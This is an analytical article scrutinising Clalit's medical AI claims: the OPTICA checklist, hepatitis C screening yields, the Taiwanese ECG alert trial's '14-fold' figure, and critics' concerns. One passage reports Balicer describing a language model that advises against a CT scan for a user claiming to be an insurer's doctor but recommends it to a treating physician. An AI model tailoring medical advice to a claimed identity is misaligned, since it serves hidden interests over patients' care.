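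A doctor's review of AI recommendations protects patients only if doctors sometimes reject them, and Balicer's figures don't show how often they do. According to his article, general practitioners adopt more than 100,000 recommendations a month. He told CTech that Clalit generated 100,000 in January and that a physician reviewed each one. He told Calcalist in New York that doctors adopted 200,000 a month. Use may have grown between the interviews. If the numbers generated and adopted were about the same, doctors were accepting nearly every recommendation, but he may have used "generated" and "adopted" loosely.

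Before Clalit introduces a tool, its staff put it through OPTICA, a checklist of up to 77 items in 13 sections. The sections fall into four domains, according to ynet Global's *WHO highlights Clalit AI safety model as global healthcare benchmark* (2026). Clalit's model for finding hidden hepatitis C infections can serve as an example, though the questions here are illustrations and not the checklist's own wording:

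1. Clinical suitability: does the tool meet a medical need? Hepatitis C can go unnoticed for years, and drugs can cure it, so finding it early is useful.
2. Data assessment: are the records good enough? A model that relies on past diagnoses may do badly for people who have only recently joined Clalit.
3. Development and performance: does the model rank infected people above uninfected ones, and does it do so equally well for women and men?
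4. Deployment and monitoring: who invites the patients for a test, and who checks that the model still works a year later?

Five kinds of people must take part, from a clinical expert to the person in charge of the AI infrastructure. Monitoring continues after launch because, as Balicer told ynet Global, "the product itself may change".

In a 2026 report on AI in European health systems, the WHO presented OPTICA as one of four leading approaches, which is a good sign that the checklist is thorough. Testing whether it makes patients safer would require comparing tools that passed it with tools that hospitals chose in other ways. Clalit also applies the checklist to its own tools, so an outside check would be more valuable.

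### What "100-fold" means for hepatitis C

Balicer often says that AI has made some of Clalit's work up to 100 times better. The figure comes from a study of hepatitis C screening that Dagan and colleagues published in *NEJM AI*. They developed their model on the records of 492,290 people and applied it to nearly 1.6 million Clalit members who were eligible for screening. Between August 2021 and November 2022, screening outreach covered the 2,226 people with the highest predicted risk.

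Of the 677 people in the top group, 164 agreed to a test, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Machine learning model demonstrates superior screening efficiency for hepatitis C virus carriers*. About 20 per cent of those tested had antibodies, a sign of past or present infection, and an estimated 77 per cent of those with antibodies had an active infection. These figures imply about 15.5 active infections per 100 people tested. The comparison group was 53,403 people tested under US guidelines, which recommend screening nearly all adults once.

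| People tested | Active infections per 1,000 tests | Tests per infection found |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% by predicted risk | 155 | 6.5 |
| Next 0.1% | 69 | 14.5 |
| Next 0.1% | 63 | 15.9 |
| US guideline group | 1 | 1,029 |

The model's yield was therefore 64 to 158 times higher, depending on the risk group, so "100-fold" is a fair summary. The figure describes infections found per test, and Clalit did not find 100 times as many patients. In the example Balicer gave CTech, mass screening found 38 cases among 50,000 people, and the model found the same number among 500, with a hundredth of the tests. In his later article he applied the figure to "certain diagnostic and treatment capabilities", although this study measured only screening.

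A clinic could use the saving to look for more patients, but a narrow search also misses people. In the earlier data, about a third of infected people fell outside the top 5 per cent by predicted risk, and Clalit contacted only the top 0.3 per cent.

It's also unclear how much of the gain came from AI. Clalit did not assign people to the two groups randomly, and the comparison group may have lost many of its highest-risk members to the AI group, as 2 Minute Medicine notes. Any reasonable way of ranking people by risk would also beat testing almost everyone. 2 Minute Medicine's *Incorporation of a machine learning model in hepatitis C virus screening* reports that the AI model scored 0.95 and logistic regression, a much older statistical method, scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking. Small differences on this scale can matter more at the top of the ranking,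 but the simpler method might have delivered much of the benefit.

*Hepatitis C Screening in Emergency Departments* (2025), a randomised trial that did not involve AI, shows that screening with a higher yield per test can still find fewer patients. Staff offered tests either broadly or only to patients with known risk factors. Broad screening led to 154 new diagnoses and targeted screening to 115, according to HealthDay's *Nontargeted screening approach better for identifying new hep C infection in ED*, but targeted screening needed fewer than half as many tests. In both groups, only about 12 per cent of the newly diagnosed patients completed treatment.

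Balicer says of Clalit's programme that "we are preventing cancer and cirrhosis". This claim is plausible because treatment works, but it depends on how many patients finish treatment. The reported results are counts of infections, not of liver disease cases prevented.

### The Taiwanese trial and "14-fold"

The best evidence that medical AI saves lives comes from outside Clalit. In 2024 Lin and colleagues published a randomised trial with 15,965 patients at two hospitals in Taiwan. An AI model used each patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, to predict the risk of death. In one group, doctors received a warning about high-risk patients, while in the other they saw the model's results only after the trial.

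Balicer, in *Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that week that the trial "unequivocally demonstrated" that AI tools could reduce deaths. He ended by praising an intervention that "reduces mortality up to 14-fold". The main results were:

| Outcome | With alerts | Without alerts | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause, all patients | 3.6% | 4.3% | 17% |
| Deaths from any cause, high-risk patients | 16% | 23% | 31% |
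| Cardiac deaths, high-risk patients | 0.2% | 2.4% | 93% |

The researchers had chosen the first row as their main outcome, measured over 90 days (Balicer's article says 30). The difference was seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. In *When medical AI is lifesaving*, Topol pointed out that almost all of the benefit was in the high-risk group, which had seven fewer deaths per 100 patients.

Balicer's "14-fold" comes from the last row. High-risk patients whose doctors got alerts died of heart causes at 0.07 times the rate of those whose doctors did not, and 1 divided by 0.07 is about 14. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.56, according to HCPLive (2024), so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from less than twofold to a hundredfold.

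The range is so wide because few of these patients died of heart causes. The figures in *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives* imply that about 9 per cent of each group, or roughly 700 people, were at high risk. That works out to one or two cardiac deaths in the group with alerts and about 16 in the group without.

Balicer says that the number applies to a high-risk subgroup and that overall mortality fell "at a more modest rate", but he doesn't give the overall rate. A reader who remembers only his last paragraph will think that AI cut deaths by a factor of 14. Mortality in the high-risk group fell by seven percentage points, and cardiac deaths account for only about two of them, so most of the patients saved would have died of something else. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, which may be why they did better.

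He also warned that alerts could overload intensive care units, and that false ones could cause "alert fatigue", when doctors start to ignore them. Without alerts, 77 per cent of high-risk patients were still alive after 90 days, so most warnings will concern people who would have survived anyway. On the trial's figures, doctors would get warnings about roughly 14 patients for each death they prevented. This figure measures something different from Balicer's 14 and is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool.

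### What newer studies add

According to Topol, none of the 88 randomised trials of medical AI published before the Taiwanese trial had aimed mainly at reducing deaths. Two years later, the Taiwanese trial was still the only randomised trial with a mortality benefit as its primary outcome in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review of AI for hospital doctors and other internists.

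Another randomised trial, published in 2025 as *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested an AI tool that reads ECGs for signs that the heart is pumping weakly. It found no significant difference in deaths (4.3 per cent of patients with the tool and 4.5 per cent without it). This doesn't refute Lin and colleagues, because deaths were a secondary outcome and the tool had a different purpose, but it does mean that a hospital can't assume one ECG tool will save lives because another did.

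There is much more evidence that AI can predict deaths, though a correct prediction helps a patient only if a doctor can act on it. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events* (Musa and Musa, 2026) covers 13 studies of such predictions, with about 5.9 million patients.

Doctors also have to use the tool well. In one trial in the 2026 review, 50 physicians worked through standard cases with or without a language model. Their median scores were 76 per cent with it and 74 per cent without. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the result is a poor guide to what current ones can do, but a capable tool can still add little if doctors use it badly.

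Balicer expects that reading scans or ECGs without AI will soon count as inappropriate care. The Taiwanese trial is a good reason to try that tool elsewhere, but it isn't enough to support a general rule. Nobody has shown that AI prevents a large part of the harm in the OECD figures.

### Balicer's critics and his 2026 interviews

Balicer accepts part of this criticism. In a 2026 profile by Ben-Gurion University, he called scepticism about medical AI justified because very few systems had been rigorously evaluated by accepted medical standards. He also distinguished established machine learning from generative AI, whose fabrications and inconsistent answers remain unsolved.

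In New York he described a risk that his article had only touched on. A language model may advise against a CT scan if the user claims to be an insurance company's doctor, he told Calcalist, but recommend the same scan to a treating physician. He called this the alignment problem and said that models contain hidden values. Fact-checking a model won't reveal this fault, because either answer may be medically defensible.

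He proposed two remedies, OPTICA and a change in how countries pay for care. He favours capitation, in which a health organisation gets a fixed sum per member and so benefits from keeping people well. Capitation would remove the incentive to order unnecessary procedures. But an organisation with a fixed budget can also save money by withholding expensive care, so capitation would not settle whose interests the model should serve.

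Another critic, Shahar Shelly, who developed an AI system at Israel's Rambam hospital, warned in October 2026 that doctors' ability to think without help could weaken. He proposed that designers leave one step of each decision for the doctor to complete, according to ynet's *"Humans make more mistakes"* (2026). Doctors would then find it harder to skip their review than if they could accept a recommendation by pressing a button.

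On a panel that Balicer moderated, Dina Ben Yehuda, a senior haematologist at Hadassah hospital, said she feared a loss of compassion, which she called a medicine in its own right. The panel appeared in ynet's *"A simulation of compassion"* (2026), sponsored content from a health forum where Balicer is scientific director. He had already responded to this worry in New York, where he argued that paperwork is the bigger threat to humane medicine and that AI can take it over so doctors have time to talk to patients. But clinics could use that time to book more appointments instead.

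On the same panel, Balicer said more than 40 per cent of US doctors used AI and that no authority supervised the product they used to choose drugs. Dudi Zeltser of Ichilov hospital replied that staff needed training, since nobody could stop them from using AI, and that the tools only advised the people who made the decisions. Balicer disagreed, saying that the reassurance of having a doctor involved would not last, and that within two or three years autonomous systems would talk to patients and give them recommendations.

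This changes his argument, because a doctor's review was one of the main safeguards in his account of Clalit's systems. In his earlier article, he predicted that AI would become a "frontline caregiver", but only for simple, low-risk cases.

In November 2026, Clalit received $2 million from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, to build an assistant that will talk to patients by phone in several languages, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Google.org awards Clalit $2 million to develop AI system for patient access*. The assistant will book appointments, ask patients about their symptoms before a visit, and help decide how urgent their cases are.

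The assistant could help people who have poor internet access or don't speak the language of Clalit's website well. It will also use large language models, which carry the risk of fabricated output that Balicer said Clalit had avoided. If it misjudges how urgent a case is, it could delay care before any doctor has seen the patient. Clalit plans to begin with a pilot, which could measure how often this happens.
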